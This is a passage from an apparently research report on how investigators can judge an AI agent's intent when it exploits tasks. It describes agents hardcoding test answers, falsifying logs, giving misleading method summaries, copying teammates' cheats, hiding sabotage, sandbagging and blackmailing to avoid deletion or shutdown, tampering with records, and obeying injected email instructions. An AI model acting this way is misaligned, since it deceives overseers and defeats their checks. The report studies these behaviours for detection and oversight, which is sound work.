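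A further experiment with the same model makes that last explanation, a habit of behaving well under observation, less likely. DeepSeek had to write a type-checking hook for a library with 258 errors, and in 69 of 100 runs it did not repair them. Usually it wrote a hook that checked only the files about to be committed. When the researchers told it that a grader would inspect the hook, cheating fell less if the grader was a simple pattern-matching script than if it was a senior engineer. With the script as grader, the model most often switched to a hook that checked every file but ran only when a Python file was being committed. In its reasoning, it often guessed that the script would just look for the right command. A habit of behaving well under observation would not lead the model to tailor its cheating to what a particular grader could detect.

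The size of the reward mattered too. With a faulty test that nobody could pass honestly, DeepSeek wrote in the expected answer more often when one failure lost it all the credit than when it would still keep five sixths. In one version of this task, letting the model ask the user a question cut such cheating from 12.2% to 0.4%. Many of these exploits may therefore be a fallback for when the task appears to offer no acceptable way to fail.

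DeepSeek did not always act strategically, even on the same task. In another dashboard run, heavy load on the computer made the speed measurements unreliable. None was below 150 milliseconds, but DeepSeek concluded that the charts would be fast enough on a quieter machine. It marked the change as ready in 73 of 96 restarts, and in 55 of 57 when told that the test was back on. In its reasoning, it was willing to let the test decide and was not trying to evade it. A finding about one incident therefore does not carry over to another, even when the final act is the same.

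GPT-OSS-120B gave the clearest signs of knowing that people would object. In the number-guessing task, it cheated in 41 of 98 runs. When the researchers told it that a grader would read the log of its guesses, it cheated about as often, in 45 of 94 runs, and in 26 of those 45 it also falsified the log. When the answer form asked for a summary of its method, it gave a misleading one in 46 of 50 cheating runs, typically describing an honest search. Cheating fell substantially only when the researchers told it that a grader would review its actual commands.

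The model now needed a convincing log to pass, so falsifying one does not prove that it separately wanted to deceive. But it had read that obtaining the number any other way counted as cheating, and it faked evidence that it had not cheated. Under the definitions used here, that is knowing misconduct and, on a small scale, scheming. The result also complicates the contrast between frontier and weaker models, because GPT-OSS-120B is well behind the frontier.

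### Copying from other agents

An agent may also exploit its environment because another agent did so first. Singh and colleagues saw a related motive in DeepSeek R1. The model found a note in which an earlier instance of itself admitted to sabotaging a test and hiding it. R1 also hid the sabotage in 46.9% of runs, compared with 7.4% when the saboteur in the note was an employee. It often reasoned that the two instances were the same model and should act consistently.

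*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied whether agents copy each other's cheating, in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents received programming problems from the benchmark by Zhong and colleagues, each with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Their instructions forbade them to get round the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not finish. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of each member's submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

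That comparison probably exaggerates the effect. The agents in those teams cheated without being prompted, so a problem that led one agent to cheat may have led its teammates to cheat anyway. In later experiments, Vaid avoided this difficulty by controlling what the agents saw. The results below are for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments.

| Change | Cheating before | Cheating after |
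|---|---|---|
| A lone agent sees code that passes the faulty test | 7% | 20% |
| One accepted cheat appears in the team's record | 44% | 96% |
| The record adds that an audit reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| The record no longer marks work as accepted or rejected | 96% | 88% |
| The agents no longer read that passing code is accepted | 96% | 81% |

The starting rate of 44% is high because these agents had read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. That sentence was enough to make many of them cheat, even without an example to copy.

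A teammate's cheat could act as permission, by suggesting that the system tolerates cheating, or it could supply a method that the agent had not thought of or could not easily write. The audit line supports the first explanation, because cheating fell by 28 points even though the line left the code unchanged. The second explains why so many agents copied cheats that nobody had approved. In one experiment, 54 of 84 agents copied the cheat with no labels and no sentence about acceptance. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. Vaid puts more weight on permission, but the method seems to matter at least as much.

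Animal researchers have run similar experiments. Pfungst kept Hans's problems the same and varied what the questioner knew, much as the audit line changed only the status of the cheat. Terrace checked how often Nim's signs repeated his teacher's, because a copied sign is poor evidence of grammar. A copied exploit is also poor evidence of ingenuity, since another agent did the searching, but it can still be intentional. An agent that copies a trick because the record shows that it passes has chosen a means to an end, and these agents had also read the rule against it.

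The effect of seeing a cheat did not always last. In the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a second problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, compared with 2% of the others, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second. Most of the effect seems to depend on what the agent can currently see, not on a lasting change in what it pursues.

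Models also differed greatly. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, however, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied hacks from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The ranking may depend on the setting or on whether a model can carry out the cheat. Every problem in Vaid's experiments was a programming task with one faulty test, so copying may be more or less common in other work.

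Investigators therefore need to find out what the agent had read. Using a loophole on the first try suggests insight only if no shared file or teammate's submission had already described it.

### What else did the change alter?

The main weakness of all these experiments is that editing a prompt may change more than the investigator intended. To test whether Kimi K2 Thinking cheated at number-guessing because the task was a serious evaluation, Singh and colleagues presented it as a casual game. Cheating fell from 76.8% to 56.5%. But in the casual version, the model's reasoning more often treated the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which encourages cheating, so the drop probably understates the effect of the evaluation setting.

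An edit can also fail to change what it was meant to change. To correct DeepSeek R1's confusion about the arithmetic test, the researchers first added a sentence saying they wanted an accurate picture of its "maximum mathematical capabilities". R1 still underperformed in 34.9% of runs, because its reasoning considered the sentence but gave more weight to the document about unlearning. Someone who had tried only this edit might have concluded that confusion was a minor factor and self-preservation a major one. Pfungst's first blinders failed in a similar way, because they were too small to stop Hans from seeing the questioner.

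The more thorough edits that nearly ended the underperformance clarified what the user wanted, but they may also have made the threat less noticeable, since one made the document longer and another moved the threat into a list of past changes. A less noticeable threat would also reduce underperformance in a model concerned with its own survival. The result still favours confusion as the explanation, because the model's reasoning was full of it, but less strongly than a fall from 60.5% to 4.2% suggests.

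Animal experimenters control for a treatment's side effects by making sure the control group has them too. Adams and Dickinson's control rats had been just as ill as the others, but had learned to dislike a different food. For DeepSeek, the notice that the dashboard test was still off served the same purpose. Gupta and colleagues also recommend showing that a change affects the behaviour in question more than closely related behaviour. If a warning about audits stops an agent from editing tests but also from writing new ones, it may only have made the agent more cautious in general.

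When no clean edit exists, Singh and colleagues suggest making several edits that target the same factor and reading the model's reasoning to check whether it noticed each one. More capable models may come to recognise edited environments as tests, and every edit would then share the same flaw. The post *why do models task game* proposes training two copies of a model on documents that give them different beliefs, then giving both the same task. One copy might be trained to believe that people audit the work of AI agents, and the other that they do not. This would avoid editing the prompt, but the extra training could change the models in ways that are even harder to trace than the side effects of changing a sentence.

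## Can an agent's written reasoning be trusted as evidence of its intent?

Researchers in model forensics get many of their hypotheses by reading what a model wrote before it acted, a kind of record that psychologists who study rats or chimpanzees don't have. An AI agent may write pages of reasoning, and a single sentence can look like a confession. In the test-file example, the agent might write "This is out of scope, but I will continue" just before it changes the two expected values.

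### What the sentence would have to do

That sentence suggests the agent knew something, but it gives no motive. Motives and knowledge need different tests. A stated motive, such as "changing these values will make the suite pass", is good evidence if the thought helped cause the edit, or if it varies reliably with whatever did, as a barometer can forecast a storm without causing it.

When an agent writes that an edit is out of scope and makes it anyway, the statement can be evidence of what the agent knew, even though that knowledge didn't cause the edit. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often the agent writes this when it is true than when it is false. If the agent writes it in 40% of runs when the developer has forbidden the edit and in 2% when the developer has allowed it, the statement is strong evidence that the agent registered the ban. If the rates are 40% and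 35%, it is very weak evidence.

### Why the text is often informative

A language model can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence while producing each small piece of text, so in a long calculation it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 which found that when a model needs written reasoning to do a task, that reasoning tends to be faithful, meaning that it reflects what determined the answer. An exploit that involves finding the scorer, working out what it checks and building an output to match is more likely to need written steps than one that involves changing two numbers. This reason for trust may weaken. The UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and OpenAI's *What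 affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better base models.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers can monitor reasoning for signs of an intent to misbehave, although some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that investigators also need a model's reasoning to work out which questions to ask, so even a monitor that could correctly answer any yes-or-no question about the model's behaviour would not replace that reasoning.

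An agent's written reasoning can suggest explanations that are hard to guess. Few people would have suspected that DeepSeek R1 hid sabotage to be consistent with an earlier instance of itself. Claude Opus 4.5 once fabricated web search results after testers had planted defamatory content about Anthropic in the real ones. Anthropic found that the model had taken the content for an attempt to manipulate it, although the fabrication looked like deception. A hypothesis taken from the reasoning can be useful even if it's false, since the investigator will test it.

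What a model writes can also change what it does. In another case from the essay, Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt that would make an older model better at maths in general, but it often copied in the answers to the sample problems. It stopped when the harness made it write after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this. Writing may have made the model notice the problem, or it may have inferred from the question what the developers cared about.

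### Hints that models don't mention

Much of the evidence against trusting written reasoning comes from experiments with planted hints. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models often leave such influences out. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Yanda Chen and colleagues later found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When reinforcement learning led models to rely on hints to earn reward, which is much closer to a test-file exploit, they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

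Newer models vary widely in how often they acknowledge that a hint influenced their answer. Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint, which changed 10,276 answers. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. In a keyword count, acknowledgements appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so an agent's closing report is probably much weaker evidence than its reasoning. The exact figures depend on the classification method, as three ways of classifying the same answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

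In these experiments the hint is part of the question, whereas an agent usually learns of a loophole from a file or a command's output. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested whether the source matters. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as one about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with a clue to the user's views. The clue came either in the user's message or from a tool. Among the answers that followed the clue, they counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user.

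All 15 models recorded that decision less often when the clue came from a tool than when it came from the user, by 8 to 77 percentage points, even though the wording was the same. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the user's views from raw material such as emails. The researchers counted only cases in which the model took no firm position without the clue, which makes it more likely that the clue influenced the answer but does not prove it for any one answer. The clues were also about opinions, not loopholes. Still, the results suggest that an agent's written reasoning is a poorer record of what it picked up from its environment than of what its user told it.

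An investigator may therefore be able to infer little from an agent's silence. For example, an agent might read a note describing a loophole and then use the loophole without mentioning the note. This example assumes a 50% prior probability that the note influenced the agent, and that an uninfluenced agent would never cite it. If influenced agents acknowledge such notes 90% of the time, silence lowers the probability of influence to about 9%. If they do so 40% of the time, silence lowers it only to about 38%.

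Models may be more likely to report influences that look harmful. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

Reasoning that omits an influence may still be real reasoning rather than a cover story. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) collected reasoning that a small model had written under the influence of a hint it never mentioned. They then gave the model the same question without the hint, added longer and longer portions of the earlier reasoning, and had it continue. The model gave the hinted answer more often as the portions grew, and the increase was usually gradual. They concluded that the model was really reasoning, but that the hint had biased many small choices. An investigator might therefore find no false sentence in such a text and still miss the main influence.

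### Confabulation

People also give sincere but false explanations of their own behaviour, which psychologists call confabulation. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers which of four pairs of stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the experimenters suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson also found that people's explanations often matched outsiders' guesses, and suggested that both groups relied on common ideas about why people do things.

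Something similar can happen in language models. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes a study in which Anthropic traced the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. In some cases, the model started from an answer it had been given and made up plausible steps leading to it. The text looked like ordinary reasoning, and only the trace showed otherwise. The paper concludes that a chain of thought was never really the model's own reasoning. That goes too far for hard problems, where the paper itself reports that the written steps have more influence on the answer.

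Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether models know more about themselves than outsiders do. They trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour. They also trained each model to predict the other's behaviour, using the same data the other learned from. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Larger models might do better, but this result gives an investigator no reason to assume that a model's explanation draws on knowledge outsiders lack.

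### Testing a stated reason

One test is to remove a sentence from the agent's written reasoning and see whether its action changes. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes early versions of this test, which deleted steps of a model's reasoning or made it answer before it had finished reasoning. But a model may write the same idea again a few lines after it is removed.

Macar and colleagues deal with this by resampling. Applied to the test-file example, their method works as follows:

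1. Go back to just before the agent wrote that changing the values would make the suite pass, and let it continue from there many times.
2. If the idea comes back later in a run, rerun from that point too, until there are enough runs in which it never appears.
3. Compare how often the agent edits the tests in those runs and in runs that keep the original sentence.

If an agent makes an edit in 80% of runs where its reasoning includes the idea of changing the values, but in only 15% of runs without that idea, the idea probably mattered. If the rate without the idea is 78%, the agent would have made nearly all of those edits anyway. One weakness of this comparison is that runs without the idea may differ in other ways. For example, the agent may not have thought of changing the values because it had found a real repair.

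Macar and colleagues used this method on the scenario in which a model facing deletion can blackmail someone. They took 20 reasoning texts that ended in blackmail from each of four open models, and generated 100 continuations for each sentence. Removing statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" had a negligible effect, about 0.001 to 0.003 on a measure of how much the mix of outcomes changed. With only two possible outcomes, a change in the blackmail rate from 50% to 53% would score about 0.002. Removing sentences that set out a plan had more effect. The statements about survival were also the easiest to remove permanently, usually taking one to four attempts.

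This is good evidence that the sentences did not drive the blackmail, but weaker evidence that self-preservation did not drive it. Every rerun still included the emails announcing the deletion. If those emails were enough to prompt the blackmail, removing the model's comment on them would change little. Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and say it is not definitive.

They also found that the effect of a replacement sentence depends on its source. Inserting handwritten expressions of doubt or ethical concern, or sentences from another model, barely changed the blackmail rate. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had produced itself at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. An investigator who edits the reasoning by hand could therefore conclude too quickly that the reasoning has no influence on behavior.

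The other test is to remove the circumstance the agent cites. If the agent writes that the expected values are out of date, the investigator can add a note from the developer confirming they are current. An agent that edits them anyway did not need that reason. DeepSeek v4 Pro remarked that nothing would check its spoiled chart colours, and a test of this kind supported that as a reason for its behaviour. In the funding-email case, by contrast, Singh and colleagues found that the motive Kimi K2.5 cited most often was not the one with the largest effect.

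Investigators should also vary circumstances that the agent does not mention. Karvonen and colleagues built an automated system that looks for odd behaviour and reruns the prompt with different edits. Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed the output of a short function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the system renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Another model helped an employee secretly bypass a safety review, and the system traced this to an instruction in the prompt to be "direct, honest, and bold". A reader looking for a motive in the model's reasoning could easily have missed either cause.

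### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text, which sometimes contain information that the text leaves out. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin that used probes, simple classifiers that read activations. The probes predicted whether the model would use a hint before it had written any reasoning, and they were as accurate as an AI monitor that read all of the reasoning afterwards.

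Activations can also provide evidence about what an agent knew. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task. Analyses of its internals indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive while it takes them. This evidence helps distinguish misalignment from a mistake, but a model could represent an act as breaking a norm without representing that this particular user would object.

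In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe activations in words and a second to reconstruct the activations from the description. The descriptions revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction and does not explicitly reward accuracy, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

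Even an accurate reading of a model's activations may not explain why the model acted as it did. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI investigator three tools for reading activations and asked it to predict which changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. The investigator did no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected the two. With one tool, the output stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the changes that made a difference. The same kinds of tools have helped investigators find quirks that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, so they may be better at detecting such quirks than at explaining ordinary behaviour.

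A similar gap affects Anthropic's reports on whether its models think they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, a judge model found internal readings that connected Claude Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed Claude's behaviour, or in which direction.

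To measure how an internal representation affects a model's behavior, researchers have to change the activations and see what the model does. Anthropic suppressed Mythos 5's representation of being graded, which changed how the model communicated during coding tasks. An investigator could similarly take an agent that edits a test file and suppress its representation that the edit will make the test suite pass. If the agent then stopped editing the file but could still repair code normally, that would be better evidence of its motive than anything it had written.

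## How much evidence should each claim about intent require?

Altering a model's activations can provide good evidence of its motive, but outside investigators rarely have enough access to do it. Many claims about an incident need much less evidence. A log may be enough to show that an agent edited a test file, but showing that it was scheming takes several experiments.

Gupta and colleagues sort evidence into three levels. Behavioural evidence shows what a model does in a particular setting and how often. Functional evidence shows that the behaviour reliably has an effect that matters for safety, such as misleading people. Causal evidence shows why the behaviour happens, which requires interventions and tests of other explanations. They recommend treating any claim about intent that lacks causal evidence as unsupported and restating it as a claim about behaviour.

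Causal evidence can also come from outside the model. An investigator can test whether a sentence in the prompt causes the behaviour by changing that sentence. Whatever the method, the change should affect the behaviour in question and little else. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Arditi and colleagues found a pattern of activations that controlled whether several open models refused requests. When they removed it, the models stopped refusing harmful requests but did about as well as before on tests of general ability, so general damage did not explain the change.

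### A standard for each claim

An agent may choose an exploit without knowing that anyone would object, or may know this and still not hide the exploit. Each of the four claims about the test-file edit therefore needs its own evidence, and the table gives a minimum for each. The second row follows the test that Heyes and Dickinson proposed for animals, and the third uses the definition of misalignment in *If we had a misalignment warning shot*. The requirement for interventions comes from Gupta and colleagues. The minimums, and the findings that would overturn each claim, are this report's synthesis of the animal and AI experiments, not a published standard.

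| Claim | Rival explanations to exclude | Least evidence | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act achieved the result | The tests would have passed anyway, or something else changed the file | Logs and file copies show the edit, and the tests fail again with the original file | The tests pass with the original file |
| The agent chose the act as a means | Accident, blind search, or a habit that ignores results | The agent does it less when it learns that the act no longer works, and less when it learns that the result is no longer useful | The agent takes in both changes and carries on as before |
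| It knew that people would object | It missed the rule, misread the task or expected approval | Its acts, reports or reasoning vary with what it has read that people want, and in the incident they match the runs in which people object | They match the runs in which people approve |
| It hid the act, or served a further goal of its own | Brief reports, obedience to the prompt, a role, or random error | It conceals more when a person could find out, or the same unprompted goal predicts what it does in several unlike tasks | It is just as silent about harmless acts, or the goal fails to predict its behaviour in new tasks |

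The second row requires two experiments because each covers a weakness in the other. In the first, the investigator tells the agent that the scorer will restore the original test file before grading. Editing the file would then no longer produce a pass, though a pass would still count. If the agent makes fewer edits, however, it may only have learned in training to behave well whenever it reads about a check. In the second experiment, the investigator tells the agent that the run no longer counts. The edit would still produce a pass, and the notice doesn't mention a check, so that habit would not explain a drop in edits. A notice about something irrelevant, such as the scorer's time zone, should not change how often the agent edits the file.

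An agent can know that people object to its editing the tests and not care, so the evidence for the third claim may show up in what it reports rather than in how often it makes the edits. Suppose an investigator runs three versions of the task many times and looks at the runs in which the agent edits the tests. The agent mentions the edit in 90% of its reports when the developer has allowed such edits, in 20% when the developer has forbidden them, and in 25% in the original task, which doesn't mention edits. The rate in the original task is close to the rate under the ban, which suggests that the agent expected an objection. A rate of 85% would suggest that it thought the edit was acceptable. The investigator should also try a ban on something unrelated, in case any ban makes the agent's reports shorter.

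If an agent responds strongly to an explicit ban, that does not by itself show that it expected objections when nobody had stated any. In experiments by Järviniemi and colleagues, telling models not to act in ways people would disapprove of had one of the largest effects on unsanctioned behaviour. The models could use this information when given it, but they may not have worked it out on their own.

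The agent must also have had access to the facts that made its act wrong. Gupta and colleagues checked DeceptionBench, a set of 150 scenarios for testing whether models deceive, and found that 27 had at least one version that left out a crucial fact. In one, a client wants help presenting the tax authority with a certificate for a $50,000 donation. The judge's instructions stated that the client had never made the donation, but the model's prompt did not include this.

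For the fourth claim, an investigator has to distinguish between hiding something from people and satisfying a scorer. GPT-OSS-120B falsified its log in the number-guessing task, but it needed a convincing log to pass. A cleaner test would accept the answer without a log and vary only whether a person was going to read one. Deception detectors that read a model's activations can't replace this test. When Gupta and colleagues tried two of them on honest answers, each detector wrongly flagged at least 87% of the answers that were sarcastic remarks and at least 87% of those in which an actor recited a dishonest line.

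The claim that an agent has a further goal requires evidence from tasks that have little in common. Hägele and colleagues emphasise that some of a model's errors are random, and an investigator who looks only at the most striking runs can find a goal that fits them afterwards. The investigator should be able to use the proposed goal to predict what the agent does in a task they have not yet run. Even then, "scheming" applies only if the agent also conceals what it is doing.

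### Rules for every claim

An investigator should report how many runs the search covered and who selected them. In 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, they reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, states that OpenAI decided which period counted as part of the incident. The company under investigation therefore set the limits of the search.

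A rise in exploits from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both four percentage points, but the first multiplies the odds of an exploit by about five and the second by less than 1.2. Järviniemi and colleagues report changes in odds for this reason. The number of runs also affects how much a comparison can show. With 100 runs in each condition, the rise from 1% to 5% is a difference between one exploit and five, which could easily happen by chance. With 1,000 runs in each, it is a difference between 10 and 50, which would almost never happen by chance.

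Investigators should write down the rival explanations before testing any of them. In their checklist for researchers, Gupta and colleagues recommend listing two to five, such as confusion, role-play and instruction following, and reporting afterwards which remain plausible. An investigator who skips this step can rule out one weak rival and treat the question as settled.

A conclusion about intent should rest on methods that would fail for different reasons. Singh and colleagues call agreement between such methods the closest available substitute for knowing the truth. Researchers can also measure a method's reliability on models whose hidden behaviour they already know. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 such models. Each has one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and does not confess to it when asked. If a method flagged 60%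 of the models with a particular behaviour and 15% of similar models without it, a positive result would have a likelihood ratio of 4. The method might be more or less reliable for behaviour that arose from ordinary training.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests a harder exercise, in which two agents do the same thing for different reasons. In its example, an agent must repay a friend but also has a covert task of sending money to an address that differs from the friend's by one letter. The researchers had a second agent pay the friend normally, then replaced the friend's address with the misspelled one throughout its transcript. Both transcripts show a payment to the same address, but a good method should incriminate only the first agent.

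"Undetermined" must also be an acceptable verdict. *Model Incrimination* reaches that verdict on whether Kimi K2 Thinking believed its shortcuts went against the user's wishes. The verdict is most useful if the investigator states which explanations remain and which experiment would distinguish them. For example, an investigator might write that the agent either missed the rule about test files or ignored it, and that nobody could rerun the task because the developer had deleted the files.

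### When to act on weak evidence

A developer may have to respond before anyone can reach a verdict. Suppose that treating an innocent agent as if it had acted with intent costs *F*, that missing real intent costs *M*, and that correct verdicts cost nothing. If the probability of intent is *p*, then acting as if intent is present has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and not doing so has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. The developer should act as if intent is present when the first cost is lower, which means when

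*p > F / (F + M)*

If the cost of a miss (*M*) is nine times the cost of a false alarm (*F*), the threshold for acting is a 10% probability of intent. For instance, a false alarm might cost $100,000 and a miss $900,000. At a 12% probability of intent, acting has an expected cost of $88,000 and not acting $108,000, so the developer should act even though the agent probably did not have the intent in question.

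Even justified precautions usually have some downside. If the precaution causes a loss of *F* whether or not the agent had the intent, the threshold becomes *F*/*M*, or about 11% in this example.

Different responses have different thresholds. If keeping more detailed logs for a month costs $1,000 and would prevent the same $900,000 loss, the threshold under the original formula is about 0.1%. If withdrawing the product by mistake would cost $2.1 million, the threshold for withdrawing it is 70%. Gupta and colleagues similarly think that behavioural evidence can justify monitoring, while functional evidence strengthens the case for restricting a model's use. They reserve causal evidence for safety arguments that must hold in new conditions.

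The probability used to decide on a response must also be the probability of the specific claim that the response addresses. An investigator might think there is a 60% chance that an agent chose an exploit, a 15% chance that it also knew people would object, and a 3% chance that it was scheming. If missing a schemer would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for precautions against scheming is 1%, so a 3% chance of scheming is enough to justify them.

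Some would go further and lower the standard of evidence itself when the possible harm is catastrophic. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that calls for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels long after the harm was apparent. Summerfield and colleagues answer a similar argument about scheming by saying that judging evidence by the stakes encourages groupthink and confirmation bias.

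A developer can account for the stakes without inflating the probability of intent, because the formula already includes them in the threshold. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 5% and the threshold for taking a precaution is 10%. A developer who raises the 5% to 15% because missing real intent would do so much harm has counted that harm twice, since it already lowered the threshold. The developer will take an unnecessary precaution, and anyone who later relies on the 15% will be misled about the agent.

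### What investigators need to record

Most of the experiments in the table require someone to rerun the incident, which is possible only if the developer has kept the right records. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods that investigators use in fields such as aviation, where an accident usually has a chain of causes. They divide the causes of AI incidents into three groups:

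- **System factors** come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, learning methods, standing instructions and harness. Training might have rewarded edits to test files.
- **Contextual factors** come from the particular task, tools and information. The developer's request might have been vague, or the test files might have been open to editing.
- **Cognitive errors** are failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out an action correctly.

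The four kinds of cognitive error roughly match the distinctions needed to judge intent. An agent that overlooked a ban on editing tests made an error of noticing, and one that mistook the expected values for out-of-date records made an error of understanding. Either could have edited the file deliberately because of its mistake. An agent that overwrote the values by mistyping a command made an error of execution and did not intend the edit. An agent that read and understood the ban but edited the file anyway made an error of choice, and its act was misalignment.

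Ezell and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. They use the categories to generate hypotheses, without assuming that agents have human-like mental states. They count both misunderstood requests and knowing violations as errors, so an investigator still needs the experiments in the table to tell them apart.

Public information about an incident may not show why an AI agent acted as it did, as in one case discussed by Ezell and colleagues. In 2025, researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, reveal confidential data, a flaw Microsoft later fixed. Copilot may have been unable to tell the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Ezell and colleagues could not tell which from the published accounts.

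To answer such questions, an investigator needs records of several kinds:

| Record | Why the investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| All prompts, and every file, web page and message the agent read | To establish what the agent could have known, and to change one item at a time |
| The agent's reasoning, actions and reports, with times | To find possible motives and the point from which to rerun |
| Inputs and outputs of the harness | To check whether an error message or warning actually reached the model |
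| Copies of the files and the state of each tool before and after | To confirm what changed and rebuild the environment |
| The exact model version and settings, such as the random seed | To run the same agent again |
| Training documents and a log of recent changes | To test whether the agent had practised the exploit |

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* treats the message history and copies of the file system as the minimum needed for a rerun. Even these may not be enough if the agent used a live website that has since changed. The essay suggests having a language model simulate the website's replies, though this would add another difference between the rerun and the original.

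Developers often don't keep the records for long. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements to store nothing by default. If nobody notices an exploit for six weeks, the evidence of why it happened may be gone. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period, and for longer when an incident needs investigation or when agents do riskier work, such as handling people's money. Because the logs can contain private information, they suggest publishing redacted versions and giving investigators the full ones on request.

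The agent must not be able to alter the records. Greenblatt reports that agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with logs to get the scorer to accept cheats. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed. An investigator who trusts such a transcript could get even the first claim in the table wrong. It is safest for the harness to write each entry to storage the agent cannot reach.

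Outside investigators also need access and should disclose the limits of that access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that its three investigators worked at OpenAI over a total of six days. It adds that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

### Does the motive matter if the developer can fix the cause?

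An engineer might object that this effort would be better spent on preventing the next incident. Protecting the test files stops an agent from editing them, whether out of habit, by mistake or with intent. Ezell and colleagues lean this way, advising analysts not to worry much about whether a cause belongs to the system or the context, and to use whichever category best helps them find a remedy.

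The objection is right about many incidents. If every explanation that is still plausible calls for the same repair, the developer can make it without determining the motive. Investigations also take a lot of work, and *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends them only for the most suspicious cases that a monitoring system flags.

But the right fix often depends on the motive, as with the model that deletes the code monitoring it. In Copilot's case, marking text from outside emails as untrusted might be enough if Copilot could not tell the hidden commands apart from its user's requests. It would help much less if Copilot had recognised the commands as malicious and obeyed them anyway.

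A developer may also need to know a model's motive to tell whether a repair has worked. Järviniemi and colleagues imagine a model that interferes with shutdown less often than others do. Its training may have weakened a tendency to preserve itself, or only a tendency to interfere with procedures that people have set up. Both changes would look the same in a shutdown test, but only the first would make the model less likely to resist a threat that doesn't resemble a shutdown. The researchers suggest comparing how often the model interferes when it can affect the outcome and when it can't, to find out which tendency changed.

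## What do the incidents of 2026 support?

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents had acted against real organisations or people during security tests. The agents' task was to break into a practice target, usually to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. The published reports are detailed enough to grade each of the four claims about intent.

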